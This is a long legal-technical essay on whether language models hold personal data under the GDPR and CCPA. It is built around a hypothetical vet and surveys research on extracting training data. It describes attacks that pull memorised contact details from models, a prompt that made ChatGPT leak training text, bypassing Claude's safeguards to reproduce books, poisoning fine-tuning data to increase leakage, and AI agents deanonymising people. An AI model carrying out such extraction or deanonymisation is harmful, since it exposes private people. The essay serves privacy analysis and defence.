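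If output C, the guess about her back, repeats her name, an identifier search will falsely flag it, because the model learned nothing about her. The CCPA covers inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone, and California's attorney general advised in 2022 that this includes inferences from public sources. One guess in a chat is hardly a profile, but an insurer that collected such guesses about its customers would have a harder time arguing that it hadn't created profiles.

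Output D, the false conviction, also contains her name, and a search cannot show whether the rest is true. The CCPA gives Anna its strongest protection here. The developer cannot argue that Anna or the courts made the conviction public, because there was no conviction, and the separate exception for matters of public concern covers only truthful information. Anna could ask the developer to correct the claim. In California, she would therefore have a stronger legal position against the model's invention of a conviction than against its disclosure of her real illness.

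## How much personal data outsiders can extract

Hamburg's fallback argument was that extracting personal data takes too much skill and effort to count as a means reasonably likely to be used. The EDPB asks whether the likelihood of extraction is insignificant. Researchers can measure that likelihood. Since 2020 they have tried to extract personal data from dozens of models, recovering anywhere from almost nothing to tens of thousands of personal details.

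Much of the variation in results comes from what the attacker already had. Some attackers could only type prompts, while others had part of the training text or the model's weights. Results also depend on whether the researchers checked the outputs against the training data, because a language model can invent a convincing email address instead of repeating a real one.

### The first demonstrations

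In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (December 2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues tested GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI had trained on public web pages. They used only the model's outputs and probabilities. From 600,000 generated passages they picked 1,800 that looked memorised, then confirmed 604 by searching the web for matches and having OpenAI check its training data. Of these, 46 named people outside the news and 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals.

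GPT-2 also reproduced text that had since disappeared from the web pages it came from, so a model could still reproduce Anna's forum post after she deleted it. It sometimes combined unrelated pieces of memorised text. One output described a real murder from 2013 but attributed it to a victim of the 2016 nightclub shooting in Orlando. The false conviction in output D could arise in the same way, from memorised text about someone else.

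In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT, which then ran on gpt-3.5-turbo. With ordinary prompts, only 0.02 percent of its output matched long passages of known web text, far less than for openly available models. The researchers then found an unusual prompt that made the model stop behaving like a chatbot, and the rate rose about 150-fold. With 200 dollars' worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, which they matched against nine terabytes of public web text. Of 15,000 outputs they checked for personal details, 16.9 percent contained memorised ones. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal details, 85.8 percent contained real ones.

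HmbBfDI's objection that this price left out most of the work is fair for the study, which aimed to prove each match. But an attacker looking for phone numbers needs less proof if most of the candidates are real.

Nasr and colleagues reported the weakness to OpenAI and gave the company 90 days before publishing. The attack did not work on any other production model they tried. Later researchers have had to find other ways to extract data from chatbots, and some have questioned whether the details earlier studies counted as leaks came from the training data.

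### Real addresses and invented ones

Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, sent 5,000 prompts to GPT-J-6B, an openly available model with six billion weights. Each prompt was an email header with the sender, recipient and subject lines left blank. On average over three runs, the replies contained 374 distinct email addresses that occur in the model's training data.

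The researchers could check this because GPT-J was trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. The Pile includes emails from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The researchers listed the 86,689 addresses that appear in both the original Enron emails and the Pile, and counted an address as verified only if it was on that list.

GPT-J generated 4,963 distinct strings per run that looked like email addresses, of which only 7.5 percent were verified. The verified share was lower for GPT-Neo-1.3B, a smaller model, when it was prompted with sentences likely to be continued with an address. It produced 1,632 strings in email format, of which 27 were verified, so counting every one as a leak would have overstated the result sixtyfold. It also produced 939 strings in phone number format, of which 15 were verified.

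The verified count can also be too low, because it leaves out real addresses from other parts of the Pile, or too high, because it includes addresses that the model may have guessed from a company's usual pattern, such as firstname.surname. A correct guess still exposes the owner's real address, but it is weaker evidence that the weights retained anything about that person.

The same confusion affects searches of the training text. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, ran detection software over the Pile and found about 1.28 million apparent US phone numbers. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated that only about 278,000 were genuine. One typical false match was 2147483647, a number programmers use as a maximum value.

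Getting the verified addresses out of GPT-J took little effort. Makhlouf and colleagues used only the text of the replies, and their 63 runs on seven models took a total of 45.5 hours on graphics processors. The blank header worked nearly as well as the opening words of real training emails, which recovered 413 addresses per run. Larger models leaked more. Among models that differed only in size, one about nine times larger than another leaked about 40 times as many real addresses.

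### Remembering or guessing

An attacker who has the text that came just before a personal detail can extract more. Subramani and colleagues took 483 hand-confirmed email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers from the Pile and gave models the words that preceded each one. The largest model, Pythia-6.9b, completed 13.6 percent of them exactly, including nearly 20 percent of the email addresses. This is close to a worst case. Someone who has the preceding text can often read the detail on the same page, so the result is better evidence of what the weights retain than of what a stranger could learn.

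Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that even this overstates memorisation, because the preceding text often gives the answer away. If a page introduces someone by their full name, a model can guess their email address without having seen it in training. The researchers tested three mGPT models in 32 languages. The models have up to 13 billion weights, and their training data is publicly known. Given the 100 tokens before each detail, the largest model completed 1.08 percent of the email addresses (527) and 0.23 percent of the phone numbers (118).

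Successful prompts already contained a string covering about 90 percent of the address on average, compared with 50 percent for failed prompts. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. Among prompts that revealed little of the answer, the success rate was almost zero in every language. The models also completed addresses that were not in their training data when the prompt revealed enough of them. When an attacker had only a person's name, about 80 percent of the correct guesses were Gmail addresses, most of them closely resembling the name.

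This is good evidence that some reported leaks are guesses. It also fits the EDPB's comparison between models trained with and without a person's data. A model that had never seen Anna's post could still guess an email address made from her first name and surname. Her address in output A is therefore much stronger evidence that it came from the training data if it doesn't resemble her name.

But excluding every prompt that resembles the answer also excludes memorised addresses that contain their owner's name, as most work addresses do. Luo and colleagues also did not examine model weights or fine-tuned models. When asked for contact details without any hint, their largest model still wrote 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, though these made up only about 0.3 percent of what it produced and included generic addresses such as "info@". Guessing also cannot explain everything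 that GPT-2 reproduced, since Carlini and colleagues recovered random strings of up to 87 characters that occurred in just one document.

The wording of the prompt matters more than its language. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) took English web pages containing contact details and translated the text before each detail into Italian, Spanish, French and German. GPT-J and the newer Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models still completed some of the details, although a sample of the translations did not appear to exist online. The models completed far fewer details when the researchers paraphrased the text, even in English. Translation leaves names unchanged, so some of these completions may be guesses of the kind Luo and colleagues describe. The results suggest that someone who remembers only the gist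 of Anna's post is much less likely to extract her data than someone who can quote it. They also suggest that a developer who tests its safeguards only in English could miss leaks in other languages.

### Text repeated often and text seen once

Anna wrote her post once, while the contact details in a company's email signature may appear hundreds of times. Makhlouf and colleagues grouped the Enron addresses by how often each occurs in the training data, and counted how many turned up in at least one of their 63 runs:

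| Occurrences in the training data | Addresses | Recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

Phone numbers followed a similar pattern, from 1.4 percent of those seen once to 26.3 percent of those seen 46 times or more.

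These figures seem to conflict with Subramani and colleagues' finding that Pythia completed 20 percent of email addresses. Part of the explanation is that they sampled occurrences, so an address that appeared a thousand times in the Pile was far more likely to enter their sample than one that appeared once. They also prompted the model with the text that originally preceded each address. Their figure mainly describes addresses that appear often in the Pile and is weak evidence about someone who appears there once.

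Repetition within a single page counts too. Carlini and colleagues studied links that one web page listed many times, and the largest version of GPT-2 reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times. If Anna's forum printed her email address under each of her posts, or if other sites copied the thread, she would move down the table. GPT-2 even reproduced the usernames of six people from a chat that was in only one training document.

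One explanation for the low rates is that models tend to treat people who rarely appear in their training data as members of a group. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) says this limits a model's ability to reconstruct details unique to one person. The size of the training set also matters. *Hubble* (2025) inserted known passages into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens and found that models memorised them less in the larger set, an effect it calls dilution.

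GPT-J was trained on the Pile, which has about 383 billion tokens, while the more recent Qwen3 models were trained on 36 trillion. A single forum post is a smaller share of the larger dataset, so it should be harder to extract from a recent model than the GPT-J results suggest. But recent models can also be much larger, which increases memorisation, and it is unclear which effect is stronger for a private person's post.

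### Filtered chatbots and downloadable weights

Hosted chatbots have safeguards that downloaded weights lack. Ahmed (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested how well these safeguards stop four commercial models from reproducing memorised books. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8 and 70.3 percent of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word, without any attempt to bypass their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards had to be bypassed first, but it then reproduced some books almost in full, with a recall of 95.8 percent in one case. GPT-4.1 took about 20 times as many attempts and stopped after 4 percent.

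The companies have since released newer models. A famous novel, like the song lyrics in the GEMA case, is also poor evidence about Anna's post. The test shows that commercial models still retained long passages in 2025 and that safeguards varied widely between companies. It did not measure how often personal data can be extracted.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) covers the more recent Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it examines whether these models leak personal information supplied to them during use, such as social security numbers or stored notes about a user. That risk exists even if the weights contain no information about anyone.

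Filters and refusals can also hide what a model retains. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a version of ChatGPT's model without the chat training, produced long matches with web text in 0.85 percent of its output, about 40 times the chat version's rate under ordinary prompts. When Nasr and colleagues gave the chat version the beginnings of passages they had already extracted from it, it completed only 3.5 percent exactly. A user whose ordinary request returned none of the text could easily have concluded that the model had not retained it.

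Besides escaping such filters, someone who has downloaded the weights can manipulate the model's internal calculations. Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, using the training data only to check the results. With Llama3-8B and the Enron emails, the best prompting method alone recovered 38,411 distinct personal names and 11,140 email addresses. Adding the manipulation raised these totals to 51,810 and 12,186. The email addresses are better evidence of memorisation, because a model can produce a common name without having memorised anything.

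But on another collection of emails, the manipulation reduced the number of addresses extracted from Llama3-8B from 3,840 to 273. Even so, it often uncovered records that prompting missed, so an attacker could combine both methods. Users of a hosted service do not have this option.

### Models trained further on private records

Companies often adapt an existing model by training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset, which is called fine-tuning. That dataset may contain customer conversations that were never on the web, and each person's record makes up a much larger share of it than Anna's post does of the Pile.

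In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) wrote invented people into medical and legal conversations and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on them. They then tried to reconstruct details about a named person from the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens. Because the people were fictional, the researchers knew every correct answer and could be sure the original model had never seen these records.

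When an attacker had only a name from the medical data, the attacker's 50 best guesses included the correct email address in 15.9 percent of cases. The rate was 7.9 percent for the original model, before fine-tuning, because many addresses resemble their owners' names, so the difference of eight percentage points is a better measure of what fine-tuning added. For the person's city, the rate rose from 11.1 to 15.7 percent, and for dates of birth it stayed near zero. An attacker who also had the person's conversation with the personal details removed found the city in 22.6 percent of cases, compared with 8.0 percent for the original model.

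The researchers also increased extraction from a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, by fine-tuning it through Google's programming interface, which gave them probabilities for only 20 candidate tokens at each step. The correct email address was among the model's 50 best guesses in 13.2 percent of cases, up from 5.5 percent before fine-tuning. This is still far from disclosing the address, because an attacker must find out which of the 50 guesses is right. Among the five best guesses, the rate rose only from 3.2 to 4.6 percent.

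In a second study, *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026), the attacker could see only the model's answers. Without any tampering with the training data, the attacker recovered 1.9 percent of the training questions almost word for word from one fine-tuned model and 2.4 percent from another. When one contributor had planted 50 manipulated examples among about 5,000, the rates rose to 5.9 and 8.8 percent. The questions were about mathematics and coding, but a company that fine-tunes a chatbot on patients' questions could expose those in the same way. If Anna's clinic did so, its chatbot would be more likely to reveal her epilepsy than a model trained on the whole web.

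### What the figures mean for "reasonably likely" and "insignificant"

For openly published models, the evidence weighs against Hamburg's position. The GPT-J experiment needed only free software, a few hours of computing and no training text, and each run yielded hundreds of real addresses. Given the cost, time and available technology, someone is reasonably likely to use such means. The defence that attackers cannot tell real addresses from invented ones is only partly convincing, because they can look many of them up.

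Hosted chatbots are harder to judge. The 2023 attack on ChatGPT was cheap, but it exploited a weakness in only one model, and the company could respond. Later tests of commercial models involved books or details that researchers had added by fine-tuning. They do not show that a stranger can routinely extract a private person's details from a current chatbot, but they also do not justify calling the likelihood insignificant.

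Most of the large extractions come from attackers who accept whatever personal data the model produces. Someone looking for Anna's details in particular would succeed much less often, especially if they knew only her name. This helps a developer only a little under the EDPB's test, which protects any data subject and does not require the attacker to have chosen the victim beforehand. These experiments also counted mainly names and contact details, so they give no rate for a sentence like output B.

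For people whose details appear once, the models reproduced three of 1,806 addresses, or 0.2 percent. The EDPB's test protects the owners of those three addresses even though the average rate looks close to insignificant. Staufer suggests treating each association between a person and a fact as a separate piece of personal data if someone can recover it by reasonably likely means, which would apply the legal test to the specific associations at risk. The 0.2 percent comes from seven fairly small models and one company's emails, so the rate for a current model could be much lower or higher.

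## What a test limited to identifiers misses

A software search for identifiers would find output A, Anna's email address, and overlook output B, "the vet in that town has epilepsy". This gap is more serious the more easily a reader can identify someone without an identifier. But every capable model would fail a broader test unless that test excluded harmless general knowledge.

### What detection software looks for

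Details with a fixed format are easy to find. An email address always has an @ sign followed by a domain name, so a programmer can write a rule, called a pattern, that finds nearly all of them. But patterns can miss unfamiliar layouts. Oh and colleagues note that a detector may recognise "(555) 123-4567" as a phone number but overlook "5551234567".

Names have no fixed format, so the software looks them up in dictionaries or uses a model trained on hand-labelled text to mark each word as part of a person's name, a place, an organisation or none of these. Such models can fail on text that differs from their training examples. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a model trained on one collection of clinical notes that found only 39 percent of the names in another collection of nursing notes, compared with 97 percent for dictionary tools.

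Better software could reduce these errors, but it would not help with output B. The sentence identifies Anna because the town has only one vet, a fact the sentence does not contain. "Vet" is an ordinary noun, and "that town" is not a place name. The user probably named the town in the question, which a search of the answers does not cover. A detector could flag every mention of an illness, but then it would flag most medical text.

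Patient records can still identify people after the standard identifiers are removed. In children's cancer care, according to *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a named specialist clinic, a rare diagnosis and a treatment date can together be enough to re-identify a record. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) presents a tool that replaces the identifiers in clinical notes with invented ones. The paper does not claim that the resulting text meets HIPAA's safe harbour, and notes that combinations of age, date and location can still single people out.

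### How few details it takes

Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that birth date, gender and postcode together single out 87 percent of people in the United States. Philippe Golle put the figure at 63 percent in 2006, according to Oh and colleagues.

The figures are so high because each of the three details, though not rare in itself, divides the remaining group again. By a rough calculation, there are about 29,000 possible birth dates for people aged up to 80, and gender doubles the number of combinations to about 58,000. If a postcode has 10,000 residents whose birth dates are spread evenly, about 84 percent of them share their combination with nobody else. With 30,000 residents, the figure is about 60 percent. In Anna's case, a job and a small town are enough to single her out.

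Most text about people is not arranged in tables, so Oh and colleagues measured how much a reader can infer from prose. They score protection for each person rather than for each string of text. They list the details that the original text reveals about a person, such as age, job and nationality, then anonymise the text and ask a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to infer the same details from what remains. The score is the share of these details that the model can no longer infer.

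The tests covered 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and 151 short invented online texts. In the judgments, name recognition software masked 99.7 percent of the direct identifiers and 92.3 percent of the indirect ones, but a language model could still infer about two-thirds of the personal details. Instructing a language model to find and remove personal details worked better, but in the judgments it still protected at most about 67 percent of them.

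Another method repeatedly attacks its own output and removes whatever the attack exploited. With GPT-4.1, it protected 87 percent of the details in the online texts but only 36 percent in the judgments. The method focuses on one person per text, and the judgments mention about four people each. Someone in Anna's position could therefore remain exposed in a client's post even if the software protected the client.

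These scores measure how much a reader can infer, not whether the reader can identify the person. Learning that an unnamed applicant is a woman and a teacher doesn't reveal who she is, and the scores weigh gender as heavily as a passport number. The judgments are also public, so the model may have learned some of them in training. The study is good evidence that the share of identifiers masked is a poor measure of what a reader can learn, but it doesn't show that a reader could name two-thirds of the people.

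### From a description to a name

Staab, Vero and colleagues showed in *Beyond Memorization* (2023) that language models could work out Reddit users' locations, occupations and incomes from passing remarks. A skilled investigator could have used the same clues, but the models made the work much cheaper. Researchers have since used models with web search to identify the person by name.

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and researchers have tested whether the scientists can be identified from them. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reports an attack that recovered 6 identities from 24 interviews by matching the research projects described in them to published papers. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues judged that they had correctly named 9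 of 33 scientists, though nobody had the true identities to check against.

Lermen and colleagues tested an AI agent on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities were known because their profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, handles and links, and gave the summary to the agent, which could search the web. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for most of the rest. Each attempt cost between 1 and 4 dollars. The researchers say these users are much easier to find than most people who post under pseudonyms, since they had not tried to hide.

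Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, created 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The best models, using web search, named the person in 47 to 48 percent of the interviews. Masking named entities, which is roughly what an identifier test requires, did little to prevent this. In a sample of interviews where models had already identified the person, at least one model could still do so in 85.3 percent after masking.

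Wen and Li also told the models to respect privacy, which reduced their accuracy from 75.1 to 21.6 percent. But 58 percent of the answers that withheld the name still described what distinguished the person. A search for identifiers would not have flagged those answers, although a reader could have used them much like output B.

Three openly available models named between 15 and 28 percent of the people without web search. They could only have used what their weights had retained, so those weights connect descriptions of people to names. For some people, the model that produces a description could therefore also supply the name.

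These people all had public web pages with enough material to build an interview from, and the rate is probably lower for most other people. Wen and Li examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 percent, but without the true identities they could not tell how many they had missed. The person in Output B is easier to identify than anyone in these interviews, because one search for the town's veterinary practice is enough. The EDPB does not expect time and cost to prevent people from using most known re-identification techniques, except where the additional information is hard to obtain.

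### Harm when nobody needs to be identified

Some privacy harm does not depend on identification at all. KC and colleagues describe a type that they call compositional, which arises from a chain of steps and meets three conditions:

- Each step is lawful by itself.
- Each step is necessary for the harm.
- The chain carries information out of the setting where the person shared it, against the norms of that setting, and this has a real effect on the person.

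In one example, a cancer survivor has a legal right not to tell insurers about the past diagnosis. The survivor turns on a chatbot's memory feature and tells the chatbot about a fear that the cancer will return. Later the survivor asks the same chatbot for help with an insurance questionnaire. Its draft doesn't mention cancer but refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. The insurer's software then rates the survivor as a higher risk.

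KC and colleagues consider two objections to the claim that every step is lawful. Using the notes for an insurance form may already exceed the purpose for which the chatbot's operator stored them, and the right not to declare a diagnosis may also cover indirect signs of it. They think a reviewer would still have to reconstruct the whole chain to notice either problem.

Neither standard handles this example well. An identifier test finds nothing, because the sensitive part of the questionnaire contains no identifiers. Asking whether someone could identify the survivor doesn't help either, because the insurer already knows who the applicant is. The information also comes from the chatbot's stored notes, so a test of the weights would miss it under any definition of personal data. Compositional harm is therefore a reason to examine how companies use AI systems, but only a weak reason to prefer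 one standard over the other for testing models.

### The limits of the broader test

If any inference about a person counted against a model, every model that knew something about vets would contain personal data about Anna. The EDPB's draft guidelines avoid this with three criteria, which update the three questions in its predecessor's 2014 guidance:

- **No Record Isolation:** the data contains no unique combination of details that relates to a single person. The more details a record contains, the harder this is to achieve.
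- **No Linkage:** nobody can match the data with information about the same person held elsewhere. Answers to an opinion survey might pass, provided they include no demographic details that lead back to the respondent.
- **No Inference:** nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from the data.

Data that passes all three tests is anonymous, and data that fails one may still be found anonymous after a closer look.

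The No Inference criterion matters most for a language model. The EDPB treats a model as data that training has condensed into correlations, and a prompt as additional information that someone uses to draw an inference. It illustrates inference from condensed data with a table that counts diagnoses by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Someone who knows these three things about a neighbour, and that the neighbour is in the table, may be able to infer the neighbour's diagnosis.

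An inference is specific if it concerns a single identified or identifiable person. To be meaningful as well, it must be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, must rely on the data being tested, and must not be obtainable from general knowledge or from data about the population at large. These last conditions narrow the criterion. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank finds from anonymised loan records that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay, and concludes that a new applicant with those characteristics is a high risk. That conclusion is personal data about the applicant, but the old records can remain anonymous because the applicant was never in them.

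### Outputs B and C with and without Anna's data

Testers can tell whether an inference relies on Anna's data by comparing a model trained on the full text, T, with one trained on T′, which leaves out everything about her. Suppose they ask each model many times, in different words, whether she has epilepsy and whether she has back trouble. The table gives invented figures for how often each model answers yes. It includes a second model trained on T because training starts from random weights, so two models trained on identical text will differ slightly.

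| Statement | Trained on T | Trained on T again | Trained on T′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna has epilepsy (output B) | 90% | 86% | 1% |
| Anna has back trouble (output C) | 41% | 38% | 40% |

The answers about epilepsy change far more when Anna's data is removed than they do between two models trained on the same text. The inference concerns one identifiable person, could affect her insurance or her business, and relies on her data. Output B therefore fails the No Inference criterion, although an identifier search would find nothing in it.

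For back trouble, removing Anna's data makes no more difference than repeating the training. Output C is also about her and could also affect her, but it comes from what the model learned about vets in general, so it is not evidence that the weights hold personal data about her.

An identifier search can cause a second mistake, because the comparison works only if T′ contains nothing about Anna. Suppose a client wrote on another website that the local vet had had an epileptic seizure. If the developer builds T′ by deleting every page that contains Anna's name or email address, the client's remark stays in. The model trained on T′ may then also produce output B, in which case the developer would wrongly attribute the mention of epilepsy to general knowledge.

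Brännvall and colleagues also describe a company that tests its model before release and then deletes the training data. If someone later asks for their data to be erased, the company can no longer repeat the comparison for that person. The EDPB would then let the company argue that the inference could have come from general knowledge. That argument may succeed for back trouble but would not for epilepsy.

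The broader test also requires a result to be accurate and reliable enough, though not certain or exact, for someone to distinguish the person and treat them differently. In one of the EDPB's examples, an analyst estimates the salaries of everyone in a large organisation but can be confident of getting only one right, without knowing whose. These estimates do not violate the No Inference criterion.

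A developer could use this reasoning as a defence when its model produces many false claims and a few true ones, but the defence fails if users can tell which claims are reliable. In Wen and Li's experiment, the six strongest models with web search proposed names that were correct 18 to 45 percent of the time. Among the names they marked as high-confidence, 89 to 97 percent were correct. That experiment concerned naming people, and models may be worse at judging their own claims about someone's health.

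### False statements and the Holmen complaint

Output D, the claim that Anna has a criminal conviction, resembles a real case. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of this was true, and nobody had ever accused him of a crime. In March 2025 the campaign group noyb (2025) filed a complaint against OpenAI on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority.

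According to the complaint, OpenAI had sent Holmen a standard reply. noyb argues that the company violated the GDPR's accuracy principle. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and train the model further until it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary restriction on processing his data and suggested a fine.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has since taken over as lead authority. In late November 2026, 20 months after the filing, noyb's case page still listed the complaint as pending, with no entry since June 2025. An earlier noyb complaint, described in Reuters' *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, that case reached a complaints unit at the Irish authority in January 2025 and was still pending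 late that year.

Lawyers disagree about whether such an invention is personal data. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), Jansen pointed out that a hallucination is new content, not a copy of an error in the training data. On this account, whether a statement is personal data depends on whether it appears to be fact or fiction. ChatGPT presented the story about Holmen as fact, under his full name, so it would be a strong candidate for personal data.

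Even if the answer was personal data, the weights need not have contained any about him. The murders in the answer cannot have come from a true record of his life. The model may have associated the question "Who is…?" with people in the news, and so generated the kind of story that makes a private person newsworthy. The EDPB's limit on accuracy leads to a similar result, since an invented crime is not a successful inference about anyone.

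The true details are more informative. The answer correctly gave his home town, Trondheim, and the number and sex of his children, and noyb describes the age difference between the sons as "eerily similar" to the real one. Only about one Norwegian in 25 lives in Trondheim, and few fathers have exactly three sons, so any one answer is unlikely to get both right by chance. But ChatGPT has answered questions about an enormous number of people, so a few striking matches would occur by chance, and people whose answers contain some true details are more likely to be alarmed and complain.

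Training a second model without Holmen's data would help to decide between these explanations, but asking the original model about invented Norwegians, as with the invented vet, would take less compute. If the model often says they have sons in Trondheim and a murder conviction, its answer about Holmen is little evidence of what the weights hold on him. If the true details appear only with his name, the weights probably retained something about him.

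The weights may also hold data about someone else. A false story about one person can contain true facts about another, as when GPT-2 attached a real murder to the wrong victim. If output D repeats a real conviction from a court report, it may be evidence that the weights hold personal data about the convicted person.

Later versions of ChatGPT can search the web, which noyb accepts may make the false story less likely to reappear. But a correct answer about Holmen could now come from a web page, so it would not show that the weights contain facts about him or that further training has removed whatever produced the original story.

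## What evidence a developer can give

To meet the GDPR's identifiable-person test, a developer has to show that its model almost never produces sentences like output B, "the vet in that town has epilepsy", about anyone in the training data. Several kinds of evidence can help show this, and some prove much more than others.

### What the EDPB's opinion lets a developer offer

In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB lists what authorities may examine when a developer claims that its model is anonymous. For the developer that copied Anna's forum, the list would work as follows:

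- **Choice of sources:** The developer can show which websites it excluded and why. If it left out health forums, it never trained the model on Anna's post.
- **Filtering:** It can show that it removed irrelevant personal data before training and considered using anonymous or pseudonymised data. If it decided against this, it should give its reasons.
- **Training methods:** It can use regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting individual examples too closely, or differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the trained model.
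- **Output controls:** Filters can stop a chatbot from repeating Anna's address, though they do not protect weights that people can download.
- **Audits:** Code reviews and internal or external audits can confirm that engineers built the model as planned.
- **Attack tests:** The developer can try to extract training text, reconstruct records or infer who was in the data. Authorities should consider the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of these tests.
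- **Documentation:** The file should include the web addresses of the sources, the attackers the developer had in mind, who tested the model, when and how, and the results. It should also include the ratio of training data to weights, since a model with few weights has less room for individual records.

The EDPB does not treat any item on this list as conclusive, and developers may use other methods that protect people equally well. It also warns that resistance to well-known attacks does not prove that a model would resist others.

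An authority that is not convinced a model is anonymous can find a breach of the accountability rule in Article 5(2) without extracting personal data from the model itself. It should then also consider whether the developer complied with the rest of the GDPR, since the developer can no longer rely on its claim of anonymity. A developer with weak evidence may do better to treat its model as personal data from the start, an option Brännvall and colleagues mention for cases where anonymity cannot be shown.

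### Formal, empirical and indirect evidence

Brännvall and colleagues sort evidence of anonymity by what it can establish. Formal evidence is a mathematical guarantee that a model reveals no more than a stated amount about anyone's data, whatever the attacker knows. Differential privacy is the main example. Empirical evidence comes from attacking the model. Indirect evidence, such as a record of how the developer chose its sources, supports a judgement about the risk but does not measure or limit it.

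Most of the EDPB's list is indirect evidence, which is easy to gather and which authorities already use. Finland's authority for the secondary use of health data, for example, asks anyone who wants to take a trained model out of its secure environment to answer 28 questions, only one of which is about attack tests. But indirect evidence is better at revealing a risk than at ruling one out. If a model performs much better on its training data than on new data, it has probably retained details of individual records. If it performs equally well on both, it may still have memorised details of a few people, because the comparison only measures average performance.

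Empirical evidence is also better at showing that a model leaks than that it is safe. A successful attack shows a leak unless it succeeded by chance or the test was flawed, but a failed attack may mean either that the model is safe or that the attack was too weak. Brännvall and colleagues therefore want developers to treat an attack test like a laboratory measurement and report its detection limit, bias and uncertainty.

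The detection limit is the smallest leak that a test reliably finds. If a test wrongly flags one record in 1,000, running it on 1,000 training records will produce three or more flags 8 percent of the time even when the model leaks nothing, so the developer needs at least four flags to distinguish a leak from chance. If exactly three records leak and the test flags all of them, the total still falls below four in 37 percent of tests. If the test flags only one leaking record in ten, about 67 records have to leak before it reliably detects the leak.

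A test is biased if it systematically reports too much or too little. In one experiment that Brännvall and colleagues cite, an attack recognised 18.9 percent of the training records when calibrated on data from the same source, but only 4.9 percent when calibrated on similar data from elsewhere. Averages can also mislead. In another study, an attack recognised 4 percent of all records but recognised the most exposed record in 99.9 percent of attempts.

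Uncertainty is the range of how many records could be leaking, given the test result. Suppose the test flags one of 1,000 records, exactly the number expected by chance. At 95 percent confidence, up to 3.7 of the records could still be leaking, and more if the attack misses some leaks.

A developer can measure how sensitive its test is by planting invented records, known as canaries, in the training text. It could write posts by fictional vets in fictional towns, train the model and check how many the attack recovers. If the attack misses most of them, its failure to find Anna's post means little. The method still assumes that real people's records are about as easy to recover as the invented ones.

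Regulators in other fields already require this kind of check. EU rules on residues in food-producing animals allow a screening method only if it wrongly passes at most 5 percent of non-compliant samples. The EDPB's draft guidelines call for developers to document their tests but set no standard for how reliable a test must be. Brännvall and colleagues raised this gap in their reply to the public consultation, which ran until 30 October 2026, according to Hunton's *EDPB adopts guidelines on anonymous data, web scraping and blockchain*.

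### If nobody out of 10,000 can be extracted

Even a perfect attack that finds nothing in a sample cannot prove that nothing can be extracted about anyone in the training data. Suppose the developer picks 10,000 people at random from that data, tries to extract something about each of them and fails every time. If the attack could extract something about a share *p* of all the people in the data, the chance that the sample included none of them would be (1 − *p*)^10,000. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.0003. The developer can therefore be 95 percent confident that the attack could extract something about at most roughly 3 people in 10,000.

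That still allows about 300 people in a million, so if the training data covers 100 million people, data about up to 30,000 of them could be extractable.

The calculation also favors the developer, because it assumes that the attack succeeds against everyone whom a real attacker could expose. If it succeeds against only half of them, the limit doubles. Testing more people lowers the limit only slowly, since it is roughly three divided by the number tested. To reach one in a million, the developer would have to test three million people, and 100 of the 100 million could still be exposed. If only one person were exposed, the developer would have to test 95 million people to have a 95 percent chance of including that person.

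The EDPB requires the likelihood to be insignificant for any data subject, so a random sample that reveals no leaks can hardly be enough by itself. A developer is more likely to find a leak if it tests for the data of people most at risk, such as those whose details appear on many pages. But such a test puts no statistical limit on the risk to everyone else, including people like Anna who appear once.

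### How differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn

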